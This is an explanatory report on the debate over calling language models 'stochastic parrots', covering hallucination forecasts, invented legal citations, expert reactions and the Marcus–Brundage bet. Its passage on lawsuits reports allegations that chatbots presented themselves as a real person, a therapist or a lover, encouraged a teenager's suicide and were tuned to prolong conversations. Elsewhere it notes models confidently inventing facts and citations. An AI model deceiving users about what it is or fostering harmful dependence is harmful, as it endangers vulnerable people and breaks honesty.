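Optimists gave more specific dates, which made them easier to prove wrong. In 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who then ran the start-up Inflection AI, predicted that hallucinations would largely disappear by 2025. In December 2025, as head of Microsoft's consumer AI, he told Bloomberg (2025) that an experimental Microsoft agent for tasks such as shopping "doesn't always get it right". In April 2024, Fortune's *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year, ex-Google AI researcher says* (2024) reported a similar forecast, and Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025.

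Hallucinations did not disappear as soon as optimists predicted, but models did improve, as the optimists expected. The best net score on the Artificial Analysis test rose from near zero to 54 within a year.

Bender took the opposite view in August 2023, telling the Associated Press, "This isn't fixable." She called the problem "inherent in the mismatch between the technology and the proposed use cases". In a prediction market based on her remark, *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2025?*, the estimated chance of a fix was at one point 8%.

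Bender was right about 2025, but her stronger claim that the problem is inherent looks doubtful. Kalai's proof applies to base models, and developers can train a chatbot to decline. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki accepts that no model can be right about everything, but argues that this doesn't explain the errors people meet in practice. A rate of 4% is still far from negligible for a lawyer or a doctor. It is far lower than the rate for GPT-4.1, which almost never declined a question it could not answer, although the two figures come from different tests.

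### Trust in fluent text

In their 2021 paper, Bender, Gebru and their co-authors also warned that readers take fluent text as something a person meant and is accountable for, even when a program wrote it.

Studies support the warning. Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported in 2025 that people overestimated how often language models' answers were right. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. In a 2024 survey of 300 Americans by Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming, about two thirds thought ChatGPT might have some degree of conscious experience.

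Expertise does not reliably protect people from citing invented sources. Pfefferkorn notes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that lawyers kept filing invented citations despite court orders, official guidance and training courses. Charlotin's database also includes judges and an arbitrator. In April 2026 a court in Québec annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on sources that did not exist. That November, the Guardian reported that a senior prosecutor in England had cited an imaginary case, which the newspaper understood had come from an AI answer during an internet search. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes the report.

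Some people also confide in chatbots. i24NEWS's *Courtroom 'hallucinations'* (2026) reports that a federal court in New York ruled that conversations with chatbots are not privileged, unlike a client's conversations with a lawyer.

The most serious claims about misplaced trust are in lawsuits. In October 2024 a mother sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son in Florida. She alleged that the chatbots had presented themselves as a real person, a licensed psychotherapist and a lover. The parties announced a settlement in January 2026. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old boy in California sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. OpenAI denied responsibility and said that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in California that November.

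The Florida case raised the question of accountability. Character.AI argued that the constitutional right to free speech protected its chatbots' output. In May 2025 the judge declined, at that stage, to hold that the output was speech. Khoo, the philosopher who compared bots to parrots in 2020, had made a similar argument on the grounds that bots do not intend to communicate.

If the allegations are true, fluent text was only part of the cause. The complaints also cite product decisions, such as giving a chatbot a human persona or training it to keep a conversation going. A base model can write just as fluently without a stable character or any memory of the user. The 2021 paper explains why people tend to believe there is a speaker behind the text, and companies decide how much their products encourage that belief.

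## What the authors say now and whether evidence can settle the matter

In May 2026 Bender wrote that "stochastic parrot" is a description, not an argument or a hypothesis. If she is right, no later result can count against the phrase, because it is not a prediction. She also granted that models trained on both images and text have some understanding, though a very thin one.

The concession is consistent with the 2020 paper, which made an exception for text paired with photographs, but it applies to many current systems, because most leading chatbots now learn from images too. By Bender's account, these chatbots understand a little, so the phrase "without any reference to meaning" is no longer strictly true of them.

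### What a description can tell a user

A description of how a model works can be false, and researchers can check it by looking inside the network. The 2021 passage describes a model as "haphazardly stitching together" sequences it has seen, and the Othello and poetry experiments count against "haphazardly". The passage also describes the model as working without any reference to meaning, and whether that is true depends on what counts as meaning. As *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* points out, Bender's 2025 book with the sociologist Alex Hanna, *The AI Con*, goes further and calls language models "nothing more than souped-up autocomplete". Evidence can count against that claim because "nothing more than" rules out anything beyond autocomplete.

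The 2020 paper forecast that no model trained only to predict text could complete "Three plus five equals", and GPT-3 proved it wrong. Bender can consistently say that the later phrase "stochastic parrot" is not a hypothesis. But the passage that introduced the phrase repeats the 2020 paper's reasoning, and Bender had already published a prediction about what models could do, so readers had some reason to take the phrase as another.

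If no result could contradict the phrase, a user can learn very little from it about what a model can do. A pocket calculator has no access to meaning in Bender and Koller's sense either, but its sums are right. Someone who wants a model to check invoices needs to know how often it gets them wrong.

The best defence of the phrase is that it refers to something text-only training data lacked, which stays true however well the model performs. Readers can also take it as a warning that their impression of a speaker comes from their own habits of interpretation. A lawyer who remembers this is more likely to look up a citation the model supplies. The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’* reports that at a lecture in 2024 Bender called "descriptive, evocative language" one of the tools that people without billions of dollars have against the commercial interests promoting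 AI.

Researchers could test how well the phrase works as a warning. They could show one group the phrase and another a table of error rates, then compare how often each group accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) suggests that the phrase would do badly. It says the phrase fits a model that has only learned to predict internet text, but argues that today's models are nothing like that and that such descriptions leave the public less able to understand what is happening.

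Margaret Mitchell, one of Bender's three co-authors on the 2021 paper, narrowed the meaning of "stochastic parrot" in a 2026 blog post. She distinguishes AI systems from the language models inside them and does not count the systems as stochastic parrots. She writes that a language model reproduces small spans of text that are probable continuations. She adds that the phrase was meant to expose the mistake of inferring intelligence from fluent language.

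Her distinction applies well to coding agents, which owe part of their success to tools and tests. It applies less well to o1-preview, which solved block puzzles without any outside checker that users could see. Post-training also changes the language model itself, so "probable continuation" no longer describes what its probabilities represent. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* interprets Mitchell's other recent work as taking the models' abilities seriously, because a 2025 paper of hers advises against autonomous agents on safety grounds.

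Other sympathetic critics have made a similar adjustment. Cybernetic Forests' *On Flocks* describes "stepping back from the stochastic parrot frame" for systems of agents, and prefers "stochastic flocks". Bender herself has a reason to avoid the sentence "AI is a stochastic parrot", because she argues in *Artificial Intelligence* (Bender, 2026) that "artificial intelligence" does not refer to a coherent set of technologies.

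### Correct "just by chance"

In a lecture at Harvey Mudd College on 12 November 2024, Bender made a stronger claim than the phrase "stochastic parrot" does. She wrote in her slides, *Don't Try to Get Answers from a Stochastic Parrot* (Bender, 2024), that when a chatbot's output is correct, "this is just by chance". The Student Life reports that she compared asking a language model to asking a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives one of twenty stock answers.

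This is false in the usual sense of "chance". Someone guessing a 15-digit sum at random would be right about once in 10¹⁵ tries, whereas GPT-5, reasoning at length, got 98% of additions right with numbers of up to 15 digits. Even 2024 models did far better than a Magic 8 Ball on most factual questions.

On a more charitable reading, Bender may mean that a language model is right only by accident, like a stopped clock, whose reading does not depend on the time. The model is trained to produce plausible text, and truth is a by-product. That was a reasonable description of a base model, but it does not fit a model that developers trained on checked answers, because that training favours correct outputs.

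The slides also reject retrieval, in which a program finds relevant documents and gives them to the model, on the grounds that papier-mâché made from good data is still papier-mâché. The evidence is mixed. In the HalluHard test, web search cut Claude Opus 4.5's hallucinations roughly in half, but a great many remained.

Another of Bender's claims does not depend on chatbots being unreliable. She argues that a search chatbot that is right 95% of the time may be more dangerous than one that is right 50% of the time. As a made-up example, suppose users ask each one 100 questions. The worse one gives 50 wrong answers, but its users know it is bad and check 95% of its answers, so they believe 2.5 wrong answers on average. The better one gives five wrong answers, but its users check only 10%, so they believe 4.5. The better chatbot misleads people more only if the share of answers its users leave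 unchecked is more than ten times as large as the share for the worse one. Researchers could measure this, but they would also have to count the benefit of 45 more right answers.

She then argues that even a chatbot that was always right would be a bad way to get information. People who look through several sources refine their question, notice where the sources disagree, and learn which kinds of source exist, while someone given a single answer does none of this. This argument is about what happens to the reader, so no accuracy score can refute it. It would apply equally to a well-informed friend who never explained where their information came from.

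### Hofstadter, Knuth and LeCun

Hofstadter changed his mind about a year after he published GPT-3's answers to his absurd questions. In an interview released in mid-2023, he described the collapse of some of his core beliefs as traumatic. He had thought that deep thinking required a system that loops back on itself, and he concluded that he had been wrong about what a network could do when its signals run in only one direction. (A language model does feed each token it writes back into its input, but the computation for each token runs one way.) He was still critical of GPT-4's writing, and in an essay in The Atlantic that July he called its imitation of his own prose a travesty.

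Donald Knuth, the Stanford computer scientist who wrote *The Art of Computer Programming*, devised 20 questions for ChatGPT in 2023. He was impressed by some of the writing, but noted that its confident tone made invented facts about a novel seem credible. He decided to leave research on such systems to others and spend his time on ideas that were "authentic and trustworthy".

In early 2026 Knuth posted *Claude's Cycles*, which begins with the word "Shock!" Claude Opus 4.6 had solved a problem he had been working on for several weeks. The problem starts with all triples of whole numbers from 0 to m − 1. Three arrows leave each triple, each leading to the triple made by adding 1 to one of its numbers (m − 1 goes back to 0). The task is to divide the arrows into three round trips that each visit every triple exactly once. With guidance from a colleague of Knuth's, Claude found a rule that works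 for every odd m above 1, and Knuth wrote the proof. He remarked that he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI "one of these days".

Knuth's two verdicts are compatible because they concern different models and tasks. In 2023 ChatGPT invented facts about a book, whereas in 2026 Claude proposed constructions that a short program could test, and Knuth could then prove the general case. His change of mind is better evidence than most because he gives a specific result that readers can check without trusting his judgment.

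LeCun still thinks that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, and he left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that builds world models. According to *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, he also denies that humans are general reasoners. If humans are not general reasoners, a language model's failure on unfamiliar problems does not by itself distinguish it from people.

### Seven claims with one name

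*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a LessWrong post, separates seven claims that people make when they call a model a stochastic parrot and gives each a mock medical status. This report adds the third column below, which shows whether evidence or a definition would settle each claim.

| Version | Claim | What would decide it | Status in the post, at first and now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markovian | The model only records which tokens follow which | Evidence | Never alive; dead |
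| Optimization-artifact | Its apparent skill is brittle and collapses on unfamiliar problems | Evidence | Wounded; ill or dead |
| Unreasoning | It lacks the internal operations that make up reasoning | Evidence, once someone names the operations | Alive; ill or dead |
| Frozen | It cannot really revise its beliefs, because training has ended | Partly a definition of "revise" | Alive; dead |
| Teleological | It has no goals of its own | Partly a definition of "goal" | Alive; ill |
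| Social normative | Nobody can hold it responsible, so it does not take part in reasoning | A definition, and a choice by society | Alive; caged and unkillable |
| Spiritual | It lacks consciousness, a soul or something else beyond computation | A definition | Unkillable |

Whether the "frozen" claim is true depends partly on what counts as revising a belief. If a user writes that a meeting has moved to Thursday, a chatbot will plan for Thursday, but its weights stay the same and a new conversation starts without the correction. Someone who counts only lasting changes will say that the chatbot has not revised a belief. The post calls the claim dead, partly because newer methods let models keep learning. Those methods show that such systems can exist, but they do not settle whether an ordinary chatbot should be described as frozen.

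The Markovian claim is more complicated than the post suggests. A Markov chain is a process in which the next step depends only on the current state. GPT-2 takes at most 1,024 tokens as input, from a vocabulary of 50,257. If the "state" is that whole input, there are about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ possible full-length states, and GPT-2 is a Markov chain in the strict mathematical sense. So is any other model that draws its next token from a limited stretch of text, whether it fails at sums or proves theorems. The claim is false if it means that GPT-2 stores counts of which tokens follow which, as Stu-Bot did.

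According to the post, Marcus mostly holds the "unreasoning" view. He grants that networks have rich internal representations but thinks they are the wrong kind, because reasoning needs explicit symbols, with variables and rules that apply to any value. This theory is testable because it predicts that a network without such symbols and rules will keep failing when it has to apply familiar rules to unfamiliar content. GPT-4 failed in this way on the disguised block puzzles, and o1-preview did so much less.

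The list omits the argument on which Bender and Koller based their 2020 paper, that words need a connection to something outside language. Such a connection is different from accountability, because a camera can link "coconut" to coconuts without making anyone answerable for what the model writes. It is also different from reasoning, because a model could draw valid conclusions about coconuts without being able to identify one.

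The post's main complaint is that the shared name hides these differences. One person uses it to mean that the model is a simple program, another uses it to mean that companies should answer for the model's output, and each seems to support the other. A critic whose claim about brittleness fails can switch to arguing about accountability without admitting that anything has changed.

### Moving the goalposts

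Benjamin Todd made this complaint about Marcus in February 2025, in *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*. Todd notes that Marcus had listed questions that GPT-2 and GPT-3 got wrong, and that in each case the next model answered most of them correctly. According to Todd, Marcus had since tried new questions on ChatGPT, found mistakes and called the excitement about human-level AI a "madness of crowds". Todd objects that Marcus used the free version, when other models could already answer the questions.

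Replacing a test is legitimate in itself. Teachers write a harder exam when every pupil gets full marks, and OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified when it no longer measured what it was meant to measure. Marcus can also argue that his lists only illustrated a deeper weakness.

But a critic who treats a failure as evidence for a theory has to treat a later success as evidence against it. Suppose that a model without a world model would fail some question 90% of the time, and a model with one would fail it 50% of the time. Then

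failure favours "no world model" by 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8 to 1

success favours "a world model" by 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5 to 1

With these invented numbers, one success should change a fair observer's view more than one failure did. This assumes that the question was new to the model, and it applies only to the model that passed. A reasoning model's success is therefore weak evidence about GPT-3, but it counts against inferring from GPT-3's failures that no later language model would do better.

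Marcus says the newer models do better because they use methods he had recommended. In World Science Festival's *The Uncomfortable Truth About AI "Reasoning"*, he argues that most recent progress has come from things other than making models bigger. The gains from tools and from training on checked answers partly support this. But GPT-3's arithmetic and much of Minerva's mathematics came from larger models and more text, so scale did more than he suggested in his early articles.

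Optimists also revise their predictions after a deadline passes. Elon Musk, who had expected AI to be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025, predicted on 31 August 2026 that it would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) points out that Musk had in effect just pushed back the date. He says he offered to bet a million dollars each time and got no response.

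### Scoring 2,218 claims

To avoid judging Marcus on a few hand-picked claims, davegoldblatt had Claude and ChatGPT extract 2,218 claims from 474 posts that Marcus had published since May 2022. The models then scored the claims against the evidence as of 2 March 2026. *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* reports that, among the claims that could be checked, Marcus was right more often than wrong, and that he did best when he was specific and technical.

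The scorer explained the method in a discussion reproduced on the site's front page. Claude produced the published figures. As a cautious cross-check, ChatGPT grouped the claims into 164 themes and compared them with AI companies' documentation. Claude rated 57% of Marcus's 120 claims about hallucination as supported, and 41% of his 63 claims that AI was a financial bubble as contradicted. His claims that deep learning was "hitting a wall" also did badly, and he made more of them as the evidence against them grew.

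Nobody checked the verdicts by hand. The Claude scores came without sources or reasons, so readers cannot check the basis for them. One commenter questioned the "supported" verdict on a claim that partly automated cars were nowhere near handling real-world complexity. davegoldblatt conceded the point and called the dataset closer to a first draft than a final verdict. Models may also be poor at judging claims about models. The fact-checking site Lenz compared five AI systems on other claims and found that pairs of them agreed 53% to 75% of the time.

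Better judges would not fix the overall score, because it weights every claim equally. Another commenter on frontpage found "A cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand" among the supported claims. Someone who makes nine safe remarks and one bold, wrong forecast about the field would score 90%. The separate scores for each topic are more useful, though hallucination and the bubble together account for only 8% of the claims.

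The scoring also predates the mathematical results of September to November, which count against several of Marcus's claims about reasoning, and the market news, which may support his financial claims. Marcus (2026) wrote on 5 November that the generative AI bubble "may finally have popped", and the next day put the fall in the markets at $2.5 trillion. A fall in share prices would not show whether the models can reason.

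### A bet with a date

Marcus's bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, avoids most of these problems. They published it at the end of December 2024. It lists ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI systems can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, as decided by a panel of judges. If he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. At those odds, Brundage comes out ahead on average only if his chance of winning is above

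20,000 ÷ 22,000 ≈ 91%

Many people, or at least trained professionals, can do seven of the tasks. These include following the plot of a new film, writing a legal brief without inventing cases, learning a new video game within hours, and turning published proofs into a form a computer can check. The other three are writing books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, writing screenplays worthy of an Oscar, and making scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel, all with little or no human involvement. Brundage therefore needs at least one of those three even if AI does all seven of the others.

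As of December 2026, the bet is still open and has about a year left. The task with published proofs is close to done. The discovery task is now a real possibility, though the judges would have to decide whether mathematics counts and how much human help to allow. Alpöge guided Claude for months on the Riemann hypothesis, whereas OpenAI's agents seem to have needed much less help with the Navier–Stokes equations. The difficulty with legal briefs is reliability, since an AI system can already write one without inventing a case but may not do so every time.

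Whether writing is "Pulitzer-caliber" is still a matter of taste, so the bet needs judges. But both men committed in advance to a date, a list and a threshold, so neither can later say he meant something else. The bet does not test understanding, and its result will not settle whether the models are stochastic parrots. Marcus could win because no model has written a great novel or screenplay or made a Nobel-worthy discovery, but very few people have done any of those things either.
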